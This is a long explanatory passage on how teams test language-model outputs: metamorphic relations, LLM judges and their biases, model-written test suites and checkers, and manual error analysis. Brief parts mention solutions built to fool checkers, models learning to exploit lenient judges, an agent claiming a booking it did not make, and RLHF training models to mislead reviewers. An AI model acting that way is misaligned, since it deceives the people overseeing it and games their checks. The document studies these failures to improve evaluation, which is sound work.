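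The largest test of such relations on language models is *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, which collected 191 relations from earlier work and ran 36 of them about 560,000 times on the same three models. On average, 18% of the tests broke the relation, although the rate for individual relations ranged from zero to 80%. The researchers read more than 900 of the violations and judged 62% to be real faults, so about 38% were false alarms.

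The most common cause of false alarms was changing the input too much or too little. For example, one relation adds a spelling mistake and expects the same answer, but it turned "capital" into "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?" Many other false alarms came from poor comparison of the outputs. The false-alarm rate was much lower for some relations than for others, so a team can get below 38% by choosing relations carefully. One of the best relations swaps two names in a question about how they are related and expects the answer to reverse, for example from "parent" to "child". The models violated this relation 80% of the time, and few of those violations were false alarms.

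In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent false alarms by altering the logical form of a text instead of its words. They took reasoning problems that already had a version in formal logic, applied a law that preserves meaning, and had a language model translate the result back into English. For example, "All birds can fly" becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". A model told that Tweety is a bird should conclude from either version that Tweety can fly. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave inconsistent answers to 21% to 29% of 3,091 pairs.

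Zhou and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, or five of 360 sampled violations. That figure is probably too low, because GPT-5.4 screened the sample first and people checked only the 54 cases it flagged. If 5% of the other 306 were also false alarms, the rate would be nearly 6%. Some of the inconsistencies may also be ordinary differences between runs, since setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all random variation, although the researchers assumed it did. Even allowing for both problems, relations built on logic seem to raise far fewer false alarms than relations built on synonyms and misspellings. But they suit only problems that someone can write in formal logic, which excludes most requests for advice or a summary.

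The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes MetaRAG, a method that comes closer to checking free text, for products that retrieve documents before answering. It splits an answer into single factual statements, replaces words with synonyms and antonyms, and checks the new versions against the retrieved documents. If the answer says a fee is refundable, the documents should also support a version with a synonym and contradict one that says "non-refundable". A failure suggests that the documents don't support the statement, though it might still be true. The method doesn't check whether the documents themselves are right.

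### Consistent but wrong

A model can satisfy a metamorphic relation by making the same mistake twice. Zhou and colleagues could measure how often this happened because their problems came with answers. With the standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered both versions correctly in 61% of pairs, contradicted itself in 21%, and gave the same wrong answer to both in 18%. So 23% of the pairs that passed were wrong. Across the six models, this share ranged from about 20% to 30%.

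The larger study found the same weakness. In about 27% of its tests, the relation held even though the model's answer to the original input was wrong. The original answer was wrong and the relation broke in only about 10%, so the tests missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong original answers. In another 11%, the relation broke even though the original answer was right. Some of these were false alarms, but in others the model had answered the altered input incorrectly, which checking only the original answer would have missed.

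Repeating a failed test is a poor way to separate real faults from false alarms, because a bad change to the input can make the question meaningless, and repeating the test doesn't fix that. The researchers reran about 99,000 failed tests until each had ten results. Only 28% failed every time, while 62% failed more than half the time. Among the violations they had read, 21% of the real faults failed all ten times, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad change to the input.

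Terragni, who worked on that study, recommends choosing five to ten relations that suit the product, running them whenever the model or prompt changes, and watching for changes in the failure rate. This is sensible, though the method is imperfect. If the test inputs stay the same, badly altered inputs affect both versions, so a sharp rise in failures is more likely to have another cause. The rise could still be misleading if the new model only varies its wording more and the comparison of meanings wrongly counts that as a change in meaning.

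### Agreement between independent solutions

A team can also compare several programs written for the same problem, as Davis and Weyuker proposed with the pseudo-oracle. A disagreement proves that at least one of them is wrong only if the problem has a single right answer and allows the input. If the problem specifies a list with at least one number, for example, a correct program may do anything with an empty list.

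In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), two small language models wrote test inputs for programming-contest problems, and the researchers altered those inputs automatically to make more. They took the expected outputs from one program that the contest had accepted. Measured this way, adding the altered inputs caught 11 to 13 percentage points more faulty programs. The researchers then ran other accepted programs and removed every test on which any of them failed or disagreed, usually because the input was forbidden. The improvement vanished on one group of problems and fell to about two points on another. Adding just one more accepted program removed most of the false improvement.

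Two doctoral students examined 300 of the disputed inputs without knowing what any program had returned. Liang and colleagues estimate from the students' judgments that about 94% of all disputed inputs were invalid and about 4% were valid. The students agreed that 18 of the 300 were valid, and the original program's output was right for 13 of them. Removing every disputed test therefore discards a few good ones, so a team with time should read the disputed cases before deleting them.

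Agreement is harder to interpret, because programs can share an error. Suppose each of three programs is wrong on 10% of inputs. If their mistakes are independent, all three are wrong together on only 0.1% of inputs (0.1³). But if half of each program's mistakes come from the same misreading of a sentence in the problem, all three are wrong together on at least 5% of inputs. They will probably also agree on those inputs, since they are solving the same wrong problem, and adding more programs with the same misreading would not help the team notice it.

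Repeated answers from one model are especially likely to share errors, which is why Richter and Papadakis found whole sets of matching programs that failed their tests. Using different models or programmers should help, but they may still make the same errors if they all work from the same ambiguous description.

### Atomic and aggregated oracles

A team has to decide how many outputs to apply a check to. Dobslaw and colleagues call an oracle atomic if it judges a single run, and aggregated if it applies an atomic oracle several times and combines the results. By this definition, a metamorphic test is a limited kind of aggregated oracle, since its verdict always depends on more than one run.

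A team can run the system ten times to see how much its outputs vary, or give one output to an LLM judge ten times to see how much the judge's verdicts vary. If the team combines the results without recording which kind of repetition produced them, it can't tell whether the system or the judge is unreliable.

The team also needs a rule for turning the results into a verdict. A strict rule fails the system after any violation. A threshold rule allows some violations, for instance by requiring nine passes in ten. Dobslaw and colleagues also describe distributional rules, which report how much the results vary or how bad the worst ones are. These suit qualities that come in degrees, where a pass or fail would hide too much. The team can give some results more weight, such as those from a more reliable judge.

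Their DroidAgent runs show the value of repeating a test. With GPT-4o, one run in ten failed, so a developer who ran the test once could easily have seen a failure and started looking for a fault in a system that usually worked. With GPT-3.5, seven of the nine failures happened at a pop-up asking for permission, a pattern that a single failed run would not have revealed. The aggregated version of their test code runs the agent ten times and passes it if the share of successful runs exceeds a threshold.

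Dobslaw and colleagues reviewed six popular open-source testing frameworks (Opik, DeepEval, RAGAs, Promptfoo, Phoenix and Giskard). All six supported fixed checks and LLM judges, but none explicitly supported combining repeated runs of one test or choosing the rule that turns those runs into a verdict. Only Promptfoo offered any weighting. Several could report a pass rate over a whole set of inputs, but that rate doesn't show how consistently the system passes on each input. If 70% of replies in a set are polite, the system may be polite every time for 70% of the inputs and rude every time for the rest, or polite 70% of the time for every input. In the first case the developer should study the inputs that fail, and in the second there may be nothing special about them. These tools change quickly, and a developer who thinks to repeat a test and combine the results can write the missing loop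 in a few lines.

### How many runs are enough

Checking a strict rule takes many runs, because a few runs can miss a rare violation, just as they can miss a rare interpretation of a prompt. If a system breaks a rule in 9.5% of runs, there is still about a 5% chance that 30 independent runs will all be clean (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). So after 30 clean runs, a tester can be 95% confident only that the violation rate is below about 10%.

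| Runs without a violation | Highest violation rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For more than about 30 runs, dividing three by the number of runs gives nearly the same figures. These figures apply to the inputs the team tested and may be too optimistic for others. A hundred clean replies to one prompt show very little about how the model will respond to other prompts.

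Small failure rates also matter more when a user needs success every time. Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts. Its chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. Raising that chance to 95% would require a success rate of about 98.3% per attempt. But if the user needs only one good result from three attempts, the 75% agent provides it about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). Repeated success matters more for an agent that serves customers, while one success may be enough for a tool that offers a programmer several pieces of code to choose from.

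This calculation only works with the success rate for a single task, not an average over many. If an agent always succeeds on three-quarters of its tasks and always fails on the rest, it also averages 75%, but it passes three runs in a row on 75% of the tasks, not 42%.

### Every run or most runs

Dobslaw and colleagues suggest a strict rule for a requirement such as valid JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, and a majority rule for a softer one such as politeness. One reason is that a malformed reply can do much more harm than a curt one. If another program has to read the replies, a single malformed one may stop it from working, even if 29 others are valid.

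The reliability of the grader is another reason. A program that checks JSON makes essentially no mistakes, so one failing mark means a real failure. Politeness is a matter of judgment, and a grader will sometimes mark a polite reply as rude. If it does so 5% of the time, a system that is always polite has only a 21% chance of getting through 30 replies without a failing mark (0.95³⁰). A rule that required all 30 to pass would therefore reject this system about four times in five, while a rule that required at least 27 passes would accept it about 94% of the time.

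Requiring most replies to be polite can also be too lenient. Even if the grader never errs, a system that is rude in 40% of its replies has about an 82% chance of being polite in at least 16 of 30, which is enough to pass a bare majority rule. The threshold should depend on how much rudeness the team would tolerate and how often the grader is wrong. Some lapses of tone, such as racial insults, may be too serious to allow even once, so a team that accepts three curt replies in 30 would still need a separate, strict check for them.

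## Can a language model write the tests or judge the outputs?

Ordinary code can't check whether a reply is polite or a summary is fair, so developers often use another language model. The model can decide whether one output is acceptable, or it can write the tests or answer key used to check every later output. In the recipe app, judging means deciding whether the omelette recipe suits the request, while writing the test means describing every dinner that would suit it, including dishes nobody has suggested yet. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that models are much better at judging than at writing tests.

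### Judging one answer and listing them all

Chen and colleagues compared the two jobs by giving the same models the same problems and changing only what they asked the models to do. They chose problems whose right answers they could establish without a language model. Otherwise, they could only have checked one model's opinion against another's.

The simplest problems used a list of 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". For the judging job, the model saw one word at a time and answered yes or no. For the writing job, it listed every word that fitted the rule. Other problems used whole numbers and rules such as "is prime". A short program can compute the complete answer to both kinds. A further set asked for words with a given meaning and took its answers from WordNet, a database of English vocabulary. The researchers gave those results less weight because WordNet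 leaves out some synonyms.

They scored both jobs with F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R) and is high only when both are high. The main tests used four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, with 3 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models had to answer without writing out any working. On the word lists, the smallest model scored 0.60 for judging and 0.26 for listing, and the largest scored 0.77 and 0.48. With numbers, the largest model scored 1.00 for judging but only 0.79 for listing. It could evidently identify the numbers that qualified, so the difficulty was in producing the complete list in one go.

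The three smaller models avoided this trouble when they wrote each word rule as a short Python function, which a computer then applied to the list. Their scores rose to about 0.98 or higher. But the prompt had already stated the rule, so the models only had to translate it into code, and nobody can write a comparable function to check whether a summary is fair.

### Tests that demand too much

The same gap appeared with programs. HumanEval+ is a set of 164 programming problems with unusually thorough tests. Chen and colleagues collected 2,464 attempts at these problems, of which 1,560 passed the benchmark's tests. The Qwen models judged the attempts well, with F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.90, but the test suites they wrote from the problem descriptions accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct programs. The suites rejected 94% to 98% of the wrong programs, but a suite that rejected everything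 would reject 100% of them. Better prompts narrowed the gap without closing it. The best of four wordings raised the share of correct programs accepted by the 14-billion-parameter model's suites from 29% to 51%.

The cause was usually a wrong expected result, not broken test code. In a separate batch of 164 suites from the same model, 115 ran normally but rejected the benchmark's reference solution, while 15 crashed on it. One problem asks for a function that splits a string of brackets into groups. The description doesn't mention malformed strings, but the model's suite required the function to report an error for them. OpenAI's engineers found unstated requirements like this in SWE-bench's human-written tests too.

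Models also miscalculate expected outputs. Liang and colleagues asked two small models to write tests, each with an input and an expected output, for programming-contest problems. They looked only at inputs on which three accepted programs agreed. On 114 problems, the models' expected outputs matched those programs' outputs about 28% of the time for a 7-billion-parameter model and 50% for a 9-billion-parameter one. Each reply contained up to three tests, and the accepted programs confirmed all of them in only 2.5% and 5.1% of replies, respectively. Larger models that reason first would probably do better, but a test with a wrong expected output rejects correct programs even if its input is sensible.

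By contrast, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis found in an earlier study (2024) that language models were better at writing test oracles than at recognising correct ones. Chen and colleagues point out that the models in that study wrote one assertion at a time and judged test code rather than programs. Writing one correct assertion may well be easier than judging someone else's, but writing tests that accept every correct program is much harder.

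### Why reviewers miss omissions

Chen and colleagues measured how much harder it is for models to spot missing answers than wrong ones. They took lists of synonyms from WordNet, either added two wrong words or deleted two right ones, and asked models to correct the lists. The 7-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong words but restored only 10% and 15% of the deleted ones. The 72-billion-parameter model restored 38%, but it also proposed more than five unsupported words per list that needed no correction.

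GPT-5.1 reviewed the easier word lists, where it could see all 15 candidates and only had to apply the rule. It caught 94% of the wrong words and 64% of the missing ones, but it also proposed removals from 64% of the answer keys that were already correct and additions to 54% of them. Subtracting these false alarms leaves a gain of 30 percentage points for wrong words and 9 for missing ones, and the smaller gain could have been chance. The subtraction may overcorrect, because adding any word to a correct key is easier than naming the particular word that is missing.

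Even a perfect judge of single answers can't establish that an answer key is complete, because there may be an acceptable answer that nobody has thought of. If we knew that ten answers were acceptable, we could tell that a key with nine was incomplete, but not which answers were missing. A review that only deletes entries can make a key more precise, but it can't add the missing answers.

Chen and colleagues found that asking a model to check its own answers didn't help either. They had each model attempt a listing task ten times, pooled its answers, and asked it to judge each one. The pools contained at most 55% of the acceptable answers, and the filtered lists scored about the same as a single attempt, or worse.

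A service that generates school exercises provides some evidence of omissions in real use. An automated evaluator attributed 316 failures to missing answers and 33 to wrong ones in the answer key. But when it graded failed exercises of this kind again, it gave the same verdict only 25% of the time, so the ratio is at best a rough estimate.

An incomplete answer key does harm if developers use it for training. In one experiment, researchers trained a small Qwen model to name a number that met a description, with rewards based on either a key written by the 14-billion-parameter model or the exact answers. The written key had about 93% of the right numbers and hardly any wrong ones. Models trained with it were right 95.3% of the time, compared with 97.2% for those trained with the exact answers. For synonyms, where the written key was much worse, the gap was 18.5 percentage points. That figure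 probably exaggerates the harm, because the better-performing models had trained on the same WordNet lists used for scoring.

### Filtering and repairing the tests

A team that has one correct program can use it to filter model-written tests. Chen and colleagues propose discarding any suite that rejects that program. They tried this with suites from seven models, four of which appear below.

| Model that wrote the suites | Correct programs rejected before filtering | Correct programs rejected after filtering | Suites that survived |
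|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 58% | 1% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71% | 3% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 0% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 0% | 5% |

False rejection fell to about 5% or less for all seven models. One program is enough because most suites were either nearly sound or so wrong that they rejected almost everything. But the filter can't detect a suite that is too lenient. A quarter of Mistral's surviving suites accepted every program, and together its surviving suites caught only 54% of the wrong programs.

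Many of the discarded suites had well-chosen inputs and needed only the right expected values. The researchers ran the known-correct program on those inputs and replaced each wrong expected value with the program's output. For the separate batch of suites from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised the usable share from 21% to 69%, and the usable suites still rejected about 95% of wrong programs. Mistral's number of usable suites rose the most, more than tenfold. All the Qwen suites that still failed required an error that the description didn't mention, and replacing expected values can't fix that.

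The low false-rejection rates somewhat understate how often the suites reject correct code. The correct programs in the experiment came from Qwen models, so Qwen's suites were run on code similar in style to Qwen's own. On correct programs from other model families, false rejection rose from 1% to 6% for the filtered suites in that batch and from 4% to 8% for the repaired ones. Mistral's repaired suites rejected 16%.

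Both methods also need a program known to be correct. In a new project, that may be what the team is trying to write. If the program has a fault, the repair will copy the fault into the tests, much as happens with automatically written regression tests.

### What reasoning changed

Chen and colleagues also found the gap between judging programs and writing tests in Qwen3, Llama, Mistral, Phi-4 and Gemma models, though they did not run every task on each model. With reasoning switched off, two stronger models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, judged programs with F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.93, but their test suites accepted only 36% and 44% of correct programs.

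A low level of reasoning nearly closed the gap on the word lists, raising GPT-5.1's listing score from 0.67 to 0.98 and Claude's from 0.88 to 0.96. A model that can write out its working can apply the rule to each word in turn. The effect on test suites was mixed. On a sample of 80 problems, the share of correct programs that Claude's suites accepted rose from 49% to 79%. The share for GPT-5.1's suites fell from 39% to 32%, a change small enough to be chance. Higher levels of reasoning might have helped more.

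### Checkers for agents' work

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test-writing task and included newer models. It took 222 tasks from existing benchmarks for agents. For each task, an agent saw the instructions and the working environment, then wrote a program to check any solution. The researchers ran these programs on 4,993 hidden solutions, which included valid alternative approaches, honest mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool a checker.

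All 19 models wrote checkers that were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Depending on the model, the checkers accepted 21% to 70% of valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra, the best overall, accepted 67% and rejected 95%. Asking it for more reasoning hardly changed its overall score, perhaps because it then often used up its 20 trial runs per task before it had finished testing.

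Checkers that rejected every solution to their task produced 88% to 96% of the false rejections in the records of nine models. Running each checker on one known-correct solution would identify all of these faulty checkers. With GPT-6 Astra, a team would have to discard at least 68 to 75 of the 222 checkers, depending on the set-up, but those checkers produced over 93% of its false rejections.

Yin and colleagues read some of the faulty checkers to see what had gone wrong. In one task, an agent at a bank has to submit a card application and record why the customer wanted to close an account. The checker's list of permitted tools omitted a harmless look-up of the customer's past disputes. All nine valid solutions used that look-up, so the checker failed them. Another checker counted office items with a list of keywords that left out headphones.

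The agents had tried out their checkers before submitting them. In eight of the 16 faulty checkers that Yin and colleagues analysed, the trial solutions shared the checker's mistaken assumption. One checker for a Django repair wrongly barred changes to any file named `__init__.py`, but the agent's trial repair edited a different file, so it passed. The agents submitted the other eight checkers even though no correct trial solution had passed them. The researchers chose these 16 to explain failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each problem is.

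They suggest tracing every condition in a checker back to a requirement of the task, then running the checker on solutions that differ in whatever the task leaves open. They haven't tested this method. The method would probably have caught the missing look-up, since the task's list of tools included it.

### Setting up an LLM judge

When a language model judges a single output, its prompt contains the original request, the output and a standard. If the standard is a reference answer, the judge decides whether the output agrees with it. This works well when one right answer can be written in many ways, such as "0.5" and "1/2". It is risky when several different answers are right, because a judge with the fried rice recipe as its reference might fail the omelette for being a different dish. Judges can also be too strict about wording. The MCP-Atlas grader, for example, rejected some correct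 rewordings.

A rubric replaces the reference with a written list of criteria, and the judge marks each as met or unmet. For the recipe app, the criteria might be that the dish contains no meat and uses all three ingredients. The fried rice and the omelette can then both pass.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two outputs and picks the better one. This is convenient for ranking models because nobody has to define "good enough", but the winner may still be unacceptable. If a vegetarian asks for a recipe and both outputs contain chicken, the judge will still pick one of them. The order of the two outputs can also influence the choice, so careful testers run each comparison in both orders.

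Presentation can also sway a judge. Ballı showed three judges the same correct answer twice, once in plain text and once with a bullet point in front, and asked which was more faithful to the source. Gemini nearly always chose the plain version. GLM chose the bulleted version about 90% of the time for answers of one or two words, but 65% of the time for answers of 16 words or more. DeepSeek preferred plain text for short answers and chose the bulleted version 81% of the time for long ones. The plain version always came first, so position may explain some of these preferences, but it can't by itself explain why two of the judges' preferences changed with the length of the answer.

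Ballı cites two papers that found similar biases. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that style was the strongest bias in five judges and that order mattered little. *UDA* (2026) reports that judges favour their own outputs to differing degrees. A team can reduce the risk of this self-preference by choosing a judge from a different family than the model it is testing, but this won't remove biases the two models share, such as a preference for bullet points.

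### Too lenient or too strict

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on the work of AI agents doing investment-banking tasks, such as building a spreadsheet to value a company. Experts wrote 67 to 128 criteria for each of 24 tasks. Two bankers independently decided whether the agent's files met each criterion. They agreed on 92%, and a senior reviewer settled the rest. This produced 2,464 human verdicts, about a third of them "unmet".

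Their own judge, Gandalf, is an agent that opens the files and runs calculations on them. It made different mistakes depending on which language model it used. F1 in this table measures how well the judge identified unmet criteria.

| Model behind the judge | Unmet criteria it passed | Met criteria it failed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 115 of 831 (14%) | 111 of 1,633 (7%) | 0.864 |
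| GPT-5.4 | 37 of 831 (4%) | 156 of 1,633 (10%) | 0.892 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22 of 831 (3%) | 266 of 1,633 (16%) | 0.849 |

The difference in F1 between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol could be due to chance, but the two make very different errors, which F1 alone does not show. Gemini passed about five times as many faulty items, while GPT-6.1 Sol failed more than twice as many good ones. A team that trains a model on the verdicts should probably prefer GPT-6.1 Sol, the stricter judge, since a model can learn to exploit false acceptances. A developer who investigates every failure by hand might prefer Gemini, the more lenient one.

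A judge also needs the right evidence. Archipelago, a judge that reads text extracted from the files an agent has changed, did nearly as well as Gandalf on the banking tasks. Dücker and colleagues then tried both on personal-assistant tasks, where the agent might send a message or make a booking. Of the 160 criteria that people had judged met, Archipelago marked 80 as unmet and Gandalf marked six. Archipelago's text probably showed too little of what the agent had done with its tools. Its F1 of 0.84 hid much of the problem, because a judge that always answered "unmet" would have scored 0.75.

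Even with full access to the files, Gandalf was less accurate on some kinds of criteria than others. With Gemini 3 Flash, its error rate was about 5% on criteria that required a particular figure, 15% on those that required tracing a value from one place to another, and 16% on those about appearance. Written guidance on banking conventions made it stricter but produced no measurable gain in F1.

Experts wrote these rubrics. If a model writes the rubric instead, the team again relies on the model to define what is acceptable. *RubricBench* (2026), cited by Chen and colleagues, found that model-written rubrics fell well short of human ones, and that the models were weak at choosing the criteria, not at applying them.

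### When the judge answers "unknown"

A judge limited to yes or no must guess when the answer is unclear. Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025) allowed a third answer in *ASTRAL*, their tool for testing whether chatbots give harmful replies. Its judge labels each reply "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown" and gives a reason. To choose a judge, they tried eight models on 353 safe and 353 unsafe replies, 20 times each.

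Mistral gave no verdict on an average of 141 of the 706 replies, and Llama 3 gave none on 124. These counts may combine explicit "unknown" verdicts with missing answers, but a person would have to read the replies in either case. The paper's other counts imply that about 133 of Mistral's 141 undecided replies were unsafe, so a team that excluded undecided replies would mostly be discarding the unsafe ones it was looking for.

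Judges that always answered weren't necessarily better. Llama Guard, a model built to detect unsafe content, never abstained but labelled 226 of the 353 unsafe replies "safe". GPT-3.5 did best, leaving fewer than five replies undecided and missing about 33 unsafe ones. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest.

Whether the judge should abstain depends on the costs of a wrong verdict and a human check. If a check costs h, a wrong verdict costs e, and the judge has a probability p of being wrong, giving a verdict costs pe on average, so the judge should abstain when pe is greater than h. For example, if a check costs £2 and a wrong verdict costs £50, it should abstain whenever its chance of error exceeds 4%. This assumes that the person is always right and that the judge can estimate its own chance of error, which it may do badly.

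A check that breaks down should also count as unknown. Some checkers in VerifierBench could return "fail" after an internal error, without completing the check. Yin and colleagues recommend keeping such errors separate from failed requirements. Gandalf similarly leaves a criterion undecided if it gets no usable verdict, then retries only that criterion.

### Who checks the judge's test?

To measure how often a judge is wrong, a team needs outputs with verdicts it can trust, which is the oracle problem again. Because of this problem, Ballı at first blamed one judge's command of Turkish, when the cause was the setting that had cut false answers short.

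A controlled experiment did not expose the mistake, a setting that had damaged only the first model's false answers. About four in five of those answers were just the start of a pleasantry, such as the Turkish for "of course". Another 12% were exact copies of the true answer, so no judge could have told them apart. When Ballı had a different model write the false answers, the judge's accuracy rose from 61% to 100%, which seemed to show that the judge had particular trouble with the first model's writing. A majority vote of three judges also hid the problem, because it was right 96% of the time. With the setting corrected, the judge scored 100% on the first model's answers too, which suggests that the repaired items were too easy to reveal much about the judge.

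Ballı now recommends reading 15 to 20 items from every combination of model, language and prompt before calculating any statistics. To have a 99% chance of seeing at least one broken item, a reader must check 13 random items if 30% are broken, 21 if 20% are, and 44 if 10% are. The reader must also recognise the broken item, which is easy when a sentence stops after two words but much harder when a supposedly false answer is actually true.

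Changing a number in a true answer produces a false one that a program can check. But Ballı acknowledges that such errors can look unnatural and cover only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to program. A judge that spots every altered number may still miss a misleading summary.

Yin and colleagues found the same problem in other people's benchmarks. They dropped 45 of 267 tasks because the official checker or answer key was faulty. In 35 of these, the checker counted skipped tests as passed. For the remaining tasks, they confirmed that their hidden solutions would expose a checker that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the reference solution. A team can check the test set for an LLM judge the same way.

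## What does manual review find, and where do reviewers err?

Rules and LLM judges leave some outputs undecided. For these, Magalhaes and colleagues advise teams to plan for manual review or collaborative evaluation, and to accept the uncertainty as part of testing these systems. Otherwise, they warn, a team may test more than it needs to or record useful behaviour as a failure.

Nobody tested this advice by comparing teams that reviewed outputs carefully with teams that didn't; the students' reports only describe what each team did. Most of the teams already tested by hand, so the advice partly describes what they were already doing. Still, the reports show the sort of fault a reader can catch. One model suggested ingredients that weren't in the user's photograph, and another always chose the same correct answer in multiple-choice quizzes. Both outputs would have passed a format check, and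 a reader would notice the quiz fault only after reading several questions.

### How many teams review by hand

Professionals review outputs by hand too. For *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2024), Nahar, Kästner and colleagues interviewed 26 people working on language-model features at Microsoft and then surveyed its developers. In the survey, 76.6% reported spending manual effort on testing. One interviewee said that nobody could fully automate the process because "it requires us to keep our brain on".

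The 76.6% is the share of survey respondents who reported any manual effort. Van der Maden and colleagues incorrectly cite it as the share of effort that teams spend on manual testing. The survey's researchers emailed 12,878 people and got 332 responses, of which 182 covered language models. People who found testing laborious may have been more likely to reply.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer survey of AI agent developers, conducted between July and October 2025. Among those whose agents were in use or on trial, 74% evaluated them with human review, 52% with LLM judges and 42% with fixed rules. Only 31 people answered this question, so even if they were a random sample, the true share using human review could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. Respondents could also choose several methods, so the result doesn't support the abstract's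 statement that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation". A more telling result from the researchers' interviews is that 15 of 20 teams had no set of test tasks with expected outputs.

### From reading to tests

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evaluating AI products, call their review method error analysis. (Shankar also led the EvalGen study of criteria drift.) Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, describe the first four of these steps, and Anthropic's guide for developers covers much of the other two:

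1. Collect records of how the product handled a varied set of requests. A record, also called a trace or transcript, includes the instructions, any documents and tools the model used, and the reply.
2. Read each record and write a free note on whatever went wrong, preferably with an expert in the subject doing the reading.
3. Group similar notes into failure types and count them.
4. Keep reading until new records stop adding or changing types.
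5. Decide whether the model, the prompt or the test is at fault.
6. Turn the settled cases into tests.

Husain and Shankar suggest starting by noting only the first failure in each record, because an early mistake often causes later ones. If the recipe app mistakes spinach for basil in a photograph, the pesto recipe that follows is not a separate fault.

The final reply can also mislead a reviewer who reads nothing else. In an example from Anthropic, an agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, but it has done so only if the reservation exists in the airline's database.

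Suppose the recipe team reads 100 randomly chosen records and writes notes on 20 of them. The grouped notes might look like this:

| What the notes describe | Records | Where the fault lies | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe needs oil or soy sauce the user didn't list | 9 | Prompt, which doesn't mention basic ingredients | Decide which ones to allow, then say so in the prompt |
| Good recipe failed for lacking the words "fried rice" | 6 | Test | Replace the word check |
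| Meat in a vegetarian recipe | 3 | Probably the model, since the prompt forbids meat | Add these requests to the tests |
| Reply asks about allergies | 2 | Undecided | Ask whoever sets the requirement |

The third column is the hardest to fill in. Reading the record may show that the model never received a document it needed, or that the prompt left out a requirement. But it can't always show whether the failure came from a weak model or a badly worded prompt, so the team may have to change the model or the prompt and rerun the request several times.

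Faults in the test are often the easiest to fix and can have large effects on scores. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. The score rose to 95% after repairs, but Anthropic had also given the model a less restrictive set of tools and controls, so the repairs alone don't account for the whole rise.

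METR found a fault in the benchmark it uses to estimate how long a task AI models can complete. Some tasks told the agent to reach a certain score, but the grader required it to exceed that score, so models that followed the instruction scored lower than models that ignored it. A developer who saw only the scores would have misjudged which models were better. Anthropic now does not take a score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts.

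For the last step, Anthropic says that 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures are enough to start. Ordinary code can check some of these. For an LLM judge, *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) recommends 100 to 200 labelled examples for each failure type. If half of 100 examples should be failures, a team whose app puts meat in 3% of its vegetarian recipes would have to read about 1,700 of those recipes, chosen at random, to find 50 failures.

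Husain, quoted in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, says error analysis and evaluation took 60–80% of development time on the projects he and his colleagues worked on. That figure includes building automated checks as well as manual review. The teams on these projects had hired evaluation specialists, so other teams may spend much less.

### What three failures in 100 can show

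The recipe team found meat in three of 100 records, but the true rate may not be 3%. If p is the share of failures in a random sample of n outputs, the Wilson formula gives a range of true rates compatible with it:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. With p = 0.03 and n = 100, the range is about 1% to 8.5%. A simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives −0.3% to 6.3%, but a failure rate can't be negative.

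At 10,000 recipes a day, the team could therefore be serving meat to 100 vegetarians or to 850. Reading more narrows the range slowly:

| Failures found | Outputs read | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 1.0% to 8.5% |
| 9 | 300 | 1.6% to 5.6% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 2.1% to 4.3% |

Small samples are even worse for comparing versions. If the team changes the prompt and then finds six failures in another 100 outputs, the new rate could be anywhere from 2.8% to 12.5%, so the apparent doubling could easily be luck.

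The formula also requires a random sample, which error analysis usually doesn't use. Husain and Shankar want a pool of about 100 varied traces, and after the first 30 they let an AI agent search for likely failures. This is a good way to find failures, but it probably makes them look more common than they are. A team that wants both a list of failure types and a failure rate should draw a separate random sample for the rate.

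Finally, the range accounts for sampling error but not for reviewers' mistakes. Suppose reviewers miss 30% of failures and never reject a good output. Three recorded failures in 100 outputs would then suggest a true failure rate of about 4.3%. If the same reviewers also reject 2% of good outputs, most of the recorded failures are probably good outputs, and the best estimate of the true rate falls to about 1.5%.

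### Wrong answers that convince people

Reviewers can miss far more than 30%. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers harder to spot. RLHF rewards a model for replies that people approve of, usually by training a second model to predict their approval.

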